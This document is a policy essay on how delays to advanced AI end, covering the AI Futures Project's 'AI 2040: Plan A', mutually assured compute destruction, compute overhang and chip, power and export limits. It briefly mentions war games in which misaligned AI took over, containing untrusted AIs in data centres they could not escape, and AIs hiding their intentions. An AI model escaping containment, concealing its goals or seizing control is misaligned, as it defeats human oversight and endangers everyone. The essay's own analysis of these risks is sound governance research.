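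A deliberate delay has to be enforced, unlike one caused by technical difficulty, and its drawbacks depend on who imposes it. Bostrom finds a delay by the leading company relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it requires bureaucracy, and a national security exemption could move AI into military hands and make a coup easier. An international ban with inspections might reduce that danger. However, development could not continue anywhere if the ban outlasted its purpose, and Bostrom sees some risk that the enforcement system would lead towards global totalitarianism.

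If advanced AI is late because it is hard to build, power can also become concentrated if a single company finds the missing idea, but nobody has to monitor the world's data centres in the meantime. The danger from enforcing a deliberate delay probably depends on what inspectors are allowed to do. They need much less authority to check whether a few very large training runs have stopped than to search for research on ordinary computers. A long ban may eventually require such searches as chips and algorithms improve.

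## How a deliberate delay ends

A technical delay ends when somebody solves the problem that caused it, while a deliberate delay can end because the parties restart as planned, their agreement expires, one of them cheats, or political support collapses. How it ends matters because chips, methods and money may have accumulated in the meantime, and some endings let every developer use them at once.

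### Sudden and gradual endings

In a planned restart, governments can raise the permitted level of capability a little at a time and stop again if something goes wrong. A fixed expiry date doesn't give them this control. Developers know the date in advance, so each has a reason to install its chips and prepare its first training run by that day. If political support collapses, perhaps after an election, everyone can also restart at once, though with less time to prepare. A country that cheats can use only the inputs it controls, which may be a few hidden chips or all of its data centres. Once its rivals find out, they have a reason to restart too.

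The AI Futures Project has seen such a collapse in its war games. About ten of its roughly 100 exercises began with the United States and China already interested in a joint slowdown. In one, the players restricted the compute for AI development without checking what developers did with it. Few people could work with the models, so alignment research made little progress over several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that games went this way about twice. The games are evidence of what informed players find plausible, but only weak evidence of what governments would do.

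When a deliberate delay has an expiry date, all laboratories can start using their stored inputs at the same time. A discovery that overcomes a technical difficulty can release stored inputs just as suddenly, but at first only the laboratory that made it benefits. If the new method needs far more chips than anyone has, progress resumes only as fast as manufacturers can supply them.

A discovery can also end a deliberate delay. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan expects researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware, and limits on data centres would then achieve little. Kokotajlo responds to worries about small secret projects in general by arguing that if one of them could reach superintelligence in two years, then without an agreement the big laboratories could do it in a few months. That is a reason to prefer an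 agreement to a race, but it doesn't make the agreement last any longer.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a delay with a planned ending. The group recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040.

The two countries make their agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that they take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies must also publish what they do in their research data centres, so that rivals, academics and foreign governments can spot dangerous work within hours.

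From the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In 2035 they stop at the level of the best human experts and put vast numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment. These AIs may not be trustworthy at first, so the plan relies on data centres they could not escape. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over dangers such as the launch of nuclear weapons. The pause ends soon afterwards. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue.

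The restart therefore depends on safety rather than on a date, but there are also reasons to hurry. One is that agreements break down. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after a suspension in 2023, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another is that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat over a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may eventually need no more than a university's computers, which inspectors could hardly track. Gan's calculation of how long two countries can sustain monitoring of each other suggests a much earlier limit.

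The plan puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He has also changed his mind about how to begin, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because takeoff might start while the two countries are still negotiating.

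### If the agreement breaks down

During the delay, the world keeps building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) calculates from the plan's figures that compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

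These figures depend heavily on how much extra compute speeds up research. In Gan's model, ten times the compute makes research only about three times as fast, so the same year shrinks to five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Nobody has tested either relation over a ten-thousandfold range, and some experiments may take time no matter how many chips are available. But even a five-week takeoff would leave governments little time to respond.

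Unused algorithms add to the problem. Under the plan, companies publish their new algorithms, and the participating countries forbid those they consider too dangerous to use. Anyone who breaks the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. The number of countries and companies with enough chips and knowledge to attempt a fast takeoff also grows during the 2030s.

How much this counts against the plan depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Forethought argues that if a takeoff today were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have kept takeoff slow, with a 10 percent risk of extinction, the plan could create a new danger.

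### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes making the growth in compute reversible. If the agreement fails, each side would destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement began, which would return both to roughly the compute they had at the start. The group calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

It proposes two methods and recommends using both. Under the first, new American and Chinese chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the other country. Under the second, each country would build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in one such as Canada. China could then destroy American data centres without firing missiles at Virginia. Kokotajlo hopes that this would lower the risk of a wider war, but he still calls the situation very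 scary.

The name recalls mutually assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other. Here, though, as Forethought points out, that fear could stop a country from punishing another for breaking the agreement. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race.

The choice gets harder as economies come to depend on AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values everything it has at 100 and would lose all of it if a rival's takeoff went badly. If destroying the rival's data centres meant losing its own, worth 10, it should attack once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. If AI later runs most of the economy and the loss would be 60, it should wait until the chance exceeds 60 percent. The threat to attack therefore becomes less believable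 over the same years that takeoff becomes faster. Forethought thinks the loss would be larger still, because a cheat with working chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so the other side would have to destroy those as well.

Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to have a high economic cost, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He accepts that a country might then get away with a dangerous restart. A new American president might let companies proceed after real but incomplete progress on alignment, and other governments might worry but not stop them for fear of wrecking their own economies. He thinks the world would still be safer than it is now, since it would have had several more years to prepare. That seems right if a race today would probably end in disaster, but less clear if today's risk is modest.

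Speed is another difficulty. If takeoff lasts two weeks, inspectors who need several days to detect it may be too late, and the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before losing the data centres. It could also disable the shutdown codes and send troops to guard the buildings. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres. It also raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would mean trusting AI with a decision to use force years before AI would be considered safe enough for that under the plan.

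The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a takeoff had begun. A country might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to a takeoff, for instance if its own economy depended less on chips than its rival's. And the plan gives the two countries no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company develops a method that lets AI learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. According to the critique, either country would be unlikely to put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms.

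One of the plan's authors replies that publishing research and threatening to destroy compute would be better than the present situation even without such a procedure, and invites better proposals. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign. A minor dispute could turn into a crisis over most of the economy, and leaders would want to know in advance how to avoid that.

Another objection is to surveillance under the plan. According to the critique, the plan would guarantee private use, with nobody storing users' conversations, on only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a common AI chip), though the world would eventually have up to a million times as many. The author replies that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret.

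### What each rule leaves behind

Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability grow slowly through better software. If the agreement then broke down, developers would need years to build more chips before they could race at full speed.

Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but sees two drawbacks. A safe way of building AI might need ten times as much compute, which is manageable if the supply is growing quickly but a serious burden if it is not. An algorithm, unlike a data centre, also cannot be destroyed once it exists. Forethought replies that people will be very reluctant to destroy something as valuable as a data centre, while a government that starts by limiting chips can always allow more later. It concedes that better software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that chips are physically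 easier to remove, though removing them may be just as hard politically.

The same comparison applies to more modest rules. The entries in the table are judgements, and they assume that each rule ends overnight.

| Rule | What it leaves unused | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Chips for larger runs, and methods that need them | A jump, after the months that a large run takes |
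| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | Nothing idle, but companies can move chips to research | Research speeds up within days |
| Only older models for AI research | The help of the newest models | Research speeds up within days |
| Limits on chip production | Money, and some methods that need more chips | Mostly smooth, because factories take years to build |
| Fixed yearly growth limit | Any gap between the limit and what companies could afford | Smooth if the gap has closed, otherwise a jump |

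If the largest training run that companies can afford grows fourfold a year, a cap on training runs that stays fixed for three years leaves a 64-fold gap between what is allowed and what companies can afford. The cap also does little to slow the search for better algorithms, because final training runs use only about 10 percent of research compute, according to felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* The essay therefore recommends a cap on all research compute and a tax on use below that cap, with a cap on training runs only as a backstop.

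A rule that reserves steady minimum shares of compute for uses other than capability research slows progress much as harder research would, but a government can end it overnight. The AI Futures Project's example shares leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. If companies return to using 50 percent for it when the rule ends, research goes about 3.2 times as fast in Gan's model. Kokotajlo suggests a milder rule, with 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for all research and training, and guesses that it would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Gan's equations give a slowdown of 37 percent, so research would go about 1.6 times as fast once the rule ended. Customers would lose much of their service when either rule ended, so they might press for a gradual change.

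If a rule limits a company's researchers to older models, ending the rule only requires letting them use a newer one the company already has. In Gan's model, switching to the newest AI model doubles the speed of research if it is three tenths of takeoff ahead of the permitted one. The AI Futures Project notes that the rule slows progress most when takeoff is fast. Ending it would therefore also cause the largest jump in that case.

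*Chip production.* One commenter on Plan A thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could in many cases delay advanced AI by 15 to 30 years, without any attempt to stop algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo ranks this among about five plans that can compete with his own. Since few chips accumulate under these restrictions, a sudden end to them would do less harm than a sudden end to the other rules. The drawback is that customers also go without the chips.

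*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 proposal, would let the largest training run grow by 58 percent a year, or 100-fold per decade. The limit starts from 10^24 operations in 2022, so that nobody gains by delaying the negotiations. Under it, GPT-4 would have been delayed until March 2029. Such a limit lets runs grow fourfold over three years. If a company could have afforded 64-fold growth in that time, its largest run would be 16 times smaller than it could afford, compared with 64 times smaller if no growth had been allowed.

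The gap can close even if nobody lifts the limit. If companies stopped raising their budgets and the only growth came from chips improving at Belrose's rate, the largest run they could afford would grow by 32 percent a year. The permitted run would catch up in about 15 years, and the rule would no longer hold companies back. A tax can lose its effect in a similar way, because companies become willing to pay more as AI becomes more valuable. Such endings are probably the smoothest, but they give up the option of holding capability constant while researchers study a dangerous model.

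Felipecalerof reaches a similar preference based on how much time people get at the capability levels where preparation is most useful. A six-month pause before those levels doesn't add to the time spent at them, and may even reduce it. A slowly rising limit can extend that time while using up some of the stock. Cheating is also less tempting under such a limit than under a complete halt, because there is less to gain.

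### Pauses that never end

Fear of a jump could also make a pause permanent. The 2023 essay that compared a pause to the bans on human cloning gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no set end date. Governments might pass an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one, or demand safety standards that nobody can meet. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out.

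According to the essay, a pause will probably be extended by default, because an AI might hide its intentions and developers may be unable for decades to prove a new system safe. Overhang adds to the pressure, since the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump people expect when it ends, and the more reason they have to extend it again. But some moratoriums do end, as when scientists resumed recombinant DNA research soon after a voluntary halt in 1974.

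Bostrom suggests that a pause could also go on indefinitely because people who have agreed to launch superintelligence on a certain day may put it off each time the day comes, as people who have resolved to swim often balk at the cold water. Even if their resolve holds, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this when several developers could launch, and worries more about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body is in control.

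If raising a pause's limit on AI capabilities requires every country's consent, the most cautious country can keep the limit in place. But any country able to build advanced AI in secret can end the pause alone. This helps explain why some people fear that a pause would last forever and others that it would collapse. Better inspections make a pause less likely to collapse but more likely to become permanent.

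Indecision cannot make a technical delay permanent, because whoever finds the answer can use it. But a sudden discovery might frighten governments into a pause, which would begin with a large stock of chips already in place.

### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several could happen even without a pause. If calls for a pause fail and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may lose credibility. The campaign could also persuade governments that AI is a strategic prize, radicalise some of its supporters, or lead companies to unite against safety researchers. In 2026, however, the heads of several leading companies joined the calls for a pause.

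Other items concern pauses that happen but go wrong. A pause may come too early, so that people dismiss it as pointless and refuse another when they need it. Badly written rules may produce paperwork instead of safety, and development may move to less scrupulous countries. Governments may accuse each other of cheating. A pause might also cause a recession, after which people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

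One critic replies that many of these are descriptions of failed pauses, and that speeding up could still be worse. But anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider how it might fail, because campaigners cannot choose which version governments adopt. The critic's argument about timing is stronger, since a pause that would have been premature in 2023 may not be premature now. The critic also points out that the world economy did well before advanced AI existed.

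The critic answers Bostrom's worry about totalitarian enforcement by arguing that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This holds only while dangerous AI needs large data centres. The 2023 essay estimates that training human-level AI might eventually take as little as 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million when the essay was written.

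The critic says a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when the world agreed that continuing was safe or chose to take the risk. Such a pause would leave much less overhang when it ended. It would also need the wider enforcement and general agreement that make a permanent ban more likely.

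## Delays that are neither purely technical nor a safety choice

Much of what could slow AI in the next few years comes from scarce memory chips, power plants that take years to build, nervous investors, towns voting against data centres, and US government restrictions on who may use American chips. These are not hard research problems, and although people chose some of them, they did not do so to make AI safer. The entries in the table are judgements.

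| Limit | Who chose it | What it limits | What could pile up | Who escapes it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory shortage | Nobody | Chips | Money | Buyers with long contracts | Gradually, as factories open |
| Power shortage | Nobody | Working data centres | Chips that arrive before the power does | Companies that already have power | One site at a time |
| Falling share prices | Investors | Money | Spare factory capacity | Companies that can pay from revenue | In days for money, later for chips |
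| Local votes | Voters in each town | Building sites | Little, if developers can build elsewhere | Existing data centres, other towns | By another vote, then a year or two of building |
| US rule on remote access | The US government | Chips that Chinese companies rent | Little, because others rent the chips | Most non-Chinese customers | In days, by decision |

### Memory, power and lead times

AI chips need fast memory beside the processor, and manufacturers can't make enough of it. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, warns that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multiyear contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). A laboratory whose chip supplier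 has such a contract may hardly notice the shortage, while a smaller rival pays more or waits. The shortage therefore probably slows followers more than leaders, unlike a cap on the largest training runs, which slows only the leaders.

Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). In July some investors wondered whether record spending would lead to a glut (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). The manufacturers replied in October that complex production methods limit how fast they can add capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). They know their own factories best, but they also benefit when customers sign long contracts because they fear a long shortage. A glut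 would matter for pauses because, if factories ordered during the shortage opened in the middle of a pause, chips would be cheap and plentiful when it ended.

A lack of electricity can delay the use of chips that already exist. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, while building a very large power plant takes two to three years. A company that ordered both on the same day could have chips sitting unused for well over a year. It would presumably order the chips later or install them elsewhere, but any left unused would be an overhang, and all of them would come into use when the site got power.

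Epoch AI's larger argument is that the growth of compute slows as *lead times*, the time between planning a project and using the result, get longer. Renting up to $30 million worth of GPUs takes almost no time. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory, which developers would need if they invested around $300 billion in compute, takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Investors prefer to see what each increase in spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times delay each increase even if nobody loses interest in AI. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. With lengthening lead times, Epoch AI expects one in about 2035.

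The effect could be smaller. xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Laboratories can also keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by taking compute from other uses. But this kind of delay is unlikely to end in a jump, because a government or company that decides to build a chip factory still has to wait for it to be built.

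### A forecast of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how far a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI. It measures AI progress by the *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The evaluation group METR found that the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute for research also grew at a steady rate in those years.

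The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies the value of each unit of training compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If C and E grow at the same rate, the steady growth of compute and the time horizon implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. Halving compute's growth rate therefore doubles the horizon's doubling time, from 7 months to 14.

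Whitfill and his co-authors check part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with compute, although it levels off a little at the top. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The paper then applies the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In this scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones slip further because more of the doublings they require come after the slowdown. The delays are also longer if the levelling-off is real, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. The paper calls its scenario primarily illustrative,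 and the dates depend on OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025.

The forecast's second equation assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AIs doing research keep finding better algorithms without more chips. When an appendix adds human researchers as an input, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The number of human researchers at OpenAI has grown 1.6-fold a year, and a workforce of AIs could grow much faster.

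In Gan's equations, better models make research faster even with the same chips. An 18-month takeoff would last about 22.5 months if compute grew half as fast, and about 32 months if it did not grow at all. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, which excludes this effect, the time horizon would eventually stop growing if compute did. So a chip shortage may delay advanced AI by years if it begins before AI can do most AI research, but only by months if it begins afterwards.

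### Investors and voters

By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over 50 percent from their mid-year peak. Shares in other AI-related companies also fell because investors doubted the returns on AI and feared that slow data-centre construction would hold back spending, according to Ganglani. SK Hynix still planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion won the year before. Falling share prices leave existing chips running but make it harder to raise money for new ones, which matters most to laboratories that cannot pay for them from their own revenue.

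Investors can also change their minds quickly. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9 percent in one day after it reported record profits. If AI companies cut their orders while new factories were opening, capacity would sit unused until funding returned, and developers could then expand faster than usual. A crash could therefore leave an overhang without anyone restricting AI development.

Local voters have begun to restrict data centre construction directly. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, approving 27 measures against data centres and rejecting 13 in favour. The 27 include five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, but also two non-binding measures. Two more votes in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due in December.

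Voters worry about water, electricity, noise and land (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some bans are narrow. Four Ohio towns prohibit only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about a twelfth of what Colossus needs. Developers can also apply to another town, and a six-month moratorium is shorter than the time needed to build a data centre. So these votes have probably delayed AI very little so far. They could cause more delay if they spread, and a poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

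Widespread bans would work much like limits on chip production, and restarting after they ended would be slow because developers would still have to build. But the bans would apply only in the United States, leaving foreign rivals free to build. They would also end for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A company that brought its own power and quieter cooling might win the next vote even if safety research had made no progress.

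### The US rule on remote access

Chinese companies cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, but until recently they could rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power in the government's unit of chip performance. That threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

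The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that its aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

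The United States deliberately imposed this delay on Chinese companies. Z.ai, one of those companies, cannot end the delay and still wants to advance as fast as possible. It had hoped to finish and release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year. The rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times.

To a laboratory in this position, the rule feels much like an ordinary shortage. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had already stopped taking new subscriptions in July, months before the rule, because it lacked compute. Scarcity also gives companies a reason to use compute more efficiently. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models about three to four times its size.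 Methods that save compute remain useful when more chips become available, so Z.ai could then advance faster than the extra chips alone would allow.

Unlike a missing idea, a rule is something people can anticipate. A week before the rule took effect, Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad and traders had begun to stockpile restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

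The chips that Chinese customers give up do not stay idle for long. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres are offering them to buyers in the United States and Western Europe. The hourly rent for a B300, Nvidia's top graphics processor, fell by 7 percent in less than a month to $7.19, but was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier. New orders still take 26 to 40 weeks. At least for now, the rule moves some compute from the followers to the leaders. It may also reduce data centre construction in the region, since Nvidia has told partners there that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

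The effect on the American lead depends on how much Chinese companies rely on copying. In the constant-speed example, where the follower is six months behind, losing three quarters of its compute would halve the speed of its own research. If it kept copying at the same rate, its lag would grow only to just under seven months. The real effect is probably larger, because training on another model's outputs also takes compute.

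Washington can also lift the rule suddenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and by May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the system. If the remote-access rule were dropped too, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad again as soon as they outbid the customers who had replaced them. Their AI might then improve suddenly, but mostly by catching up with what others had already achieved.

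### Why the same limit can have different motives

A laboratory that cannot get enough chips is in much the same position whether SK Hynix has too few factories, voters have rejected its data centre or a treaty limits chip production. It uses every chip it has, so few accumulate. But two safety measures can have very different effects. A cap on training runs lets companies accumulate chips that they could use as soon as the cap ends, while a limit on chip production does not. To judge the risk of a jump, it is therefore more useful to know which input was scarce and how fast its supply could recover than to know that somebody delayed AI for safety.

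It also matters who is short of that input. If only the leaders have to wait a year, their rivals get closer. A year in which only Chinese companies lose access to chips widens the gap between them and the leaders, and a memory shortage may widen the gap between large and small companies within each country by holding back the smaller ones. All three could delay advanced AI by a similar amount while affecting competition quite differently.

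### Where motive still matters

The reason for a delay affects how a laboratory uses the time. A laboratory that stops capability research to make AI safer can move the freed compute to safety research, but one delayed by a chip shortage has no spare compute to move. It may even cut safety research first, to keep its customers and catch up with its rivals.

Trust also depends on the motive for a delay. Under a treaty that limited both countries, China would lose access to the same chips, but it would have agreed to the loss and received something in return. A rule that one country imposes to hold the other back is more likely to increase hostility, and in the racing model greater hostility makes disaster more likely.

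The two countries might also want to inspect each other's chips one day. Export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their chips, which works against the declarations a treaty would encourage from both sides. According to Stan, a B300 server now costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Servers sold this way would be among the hardest for inspectors to find.
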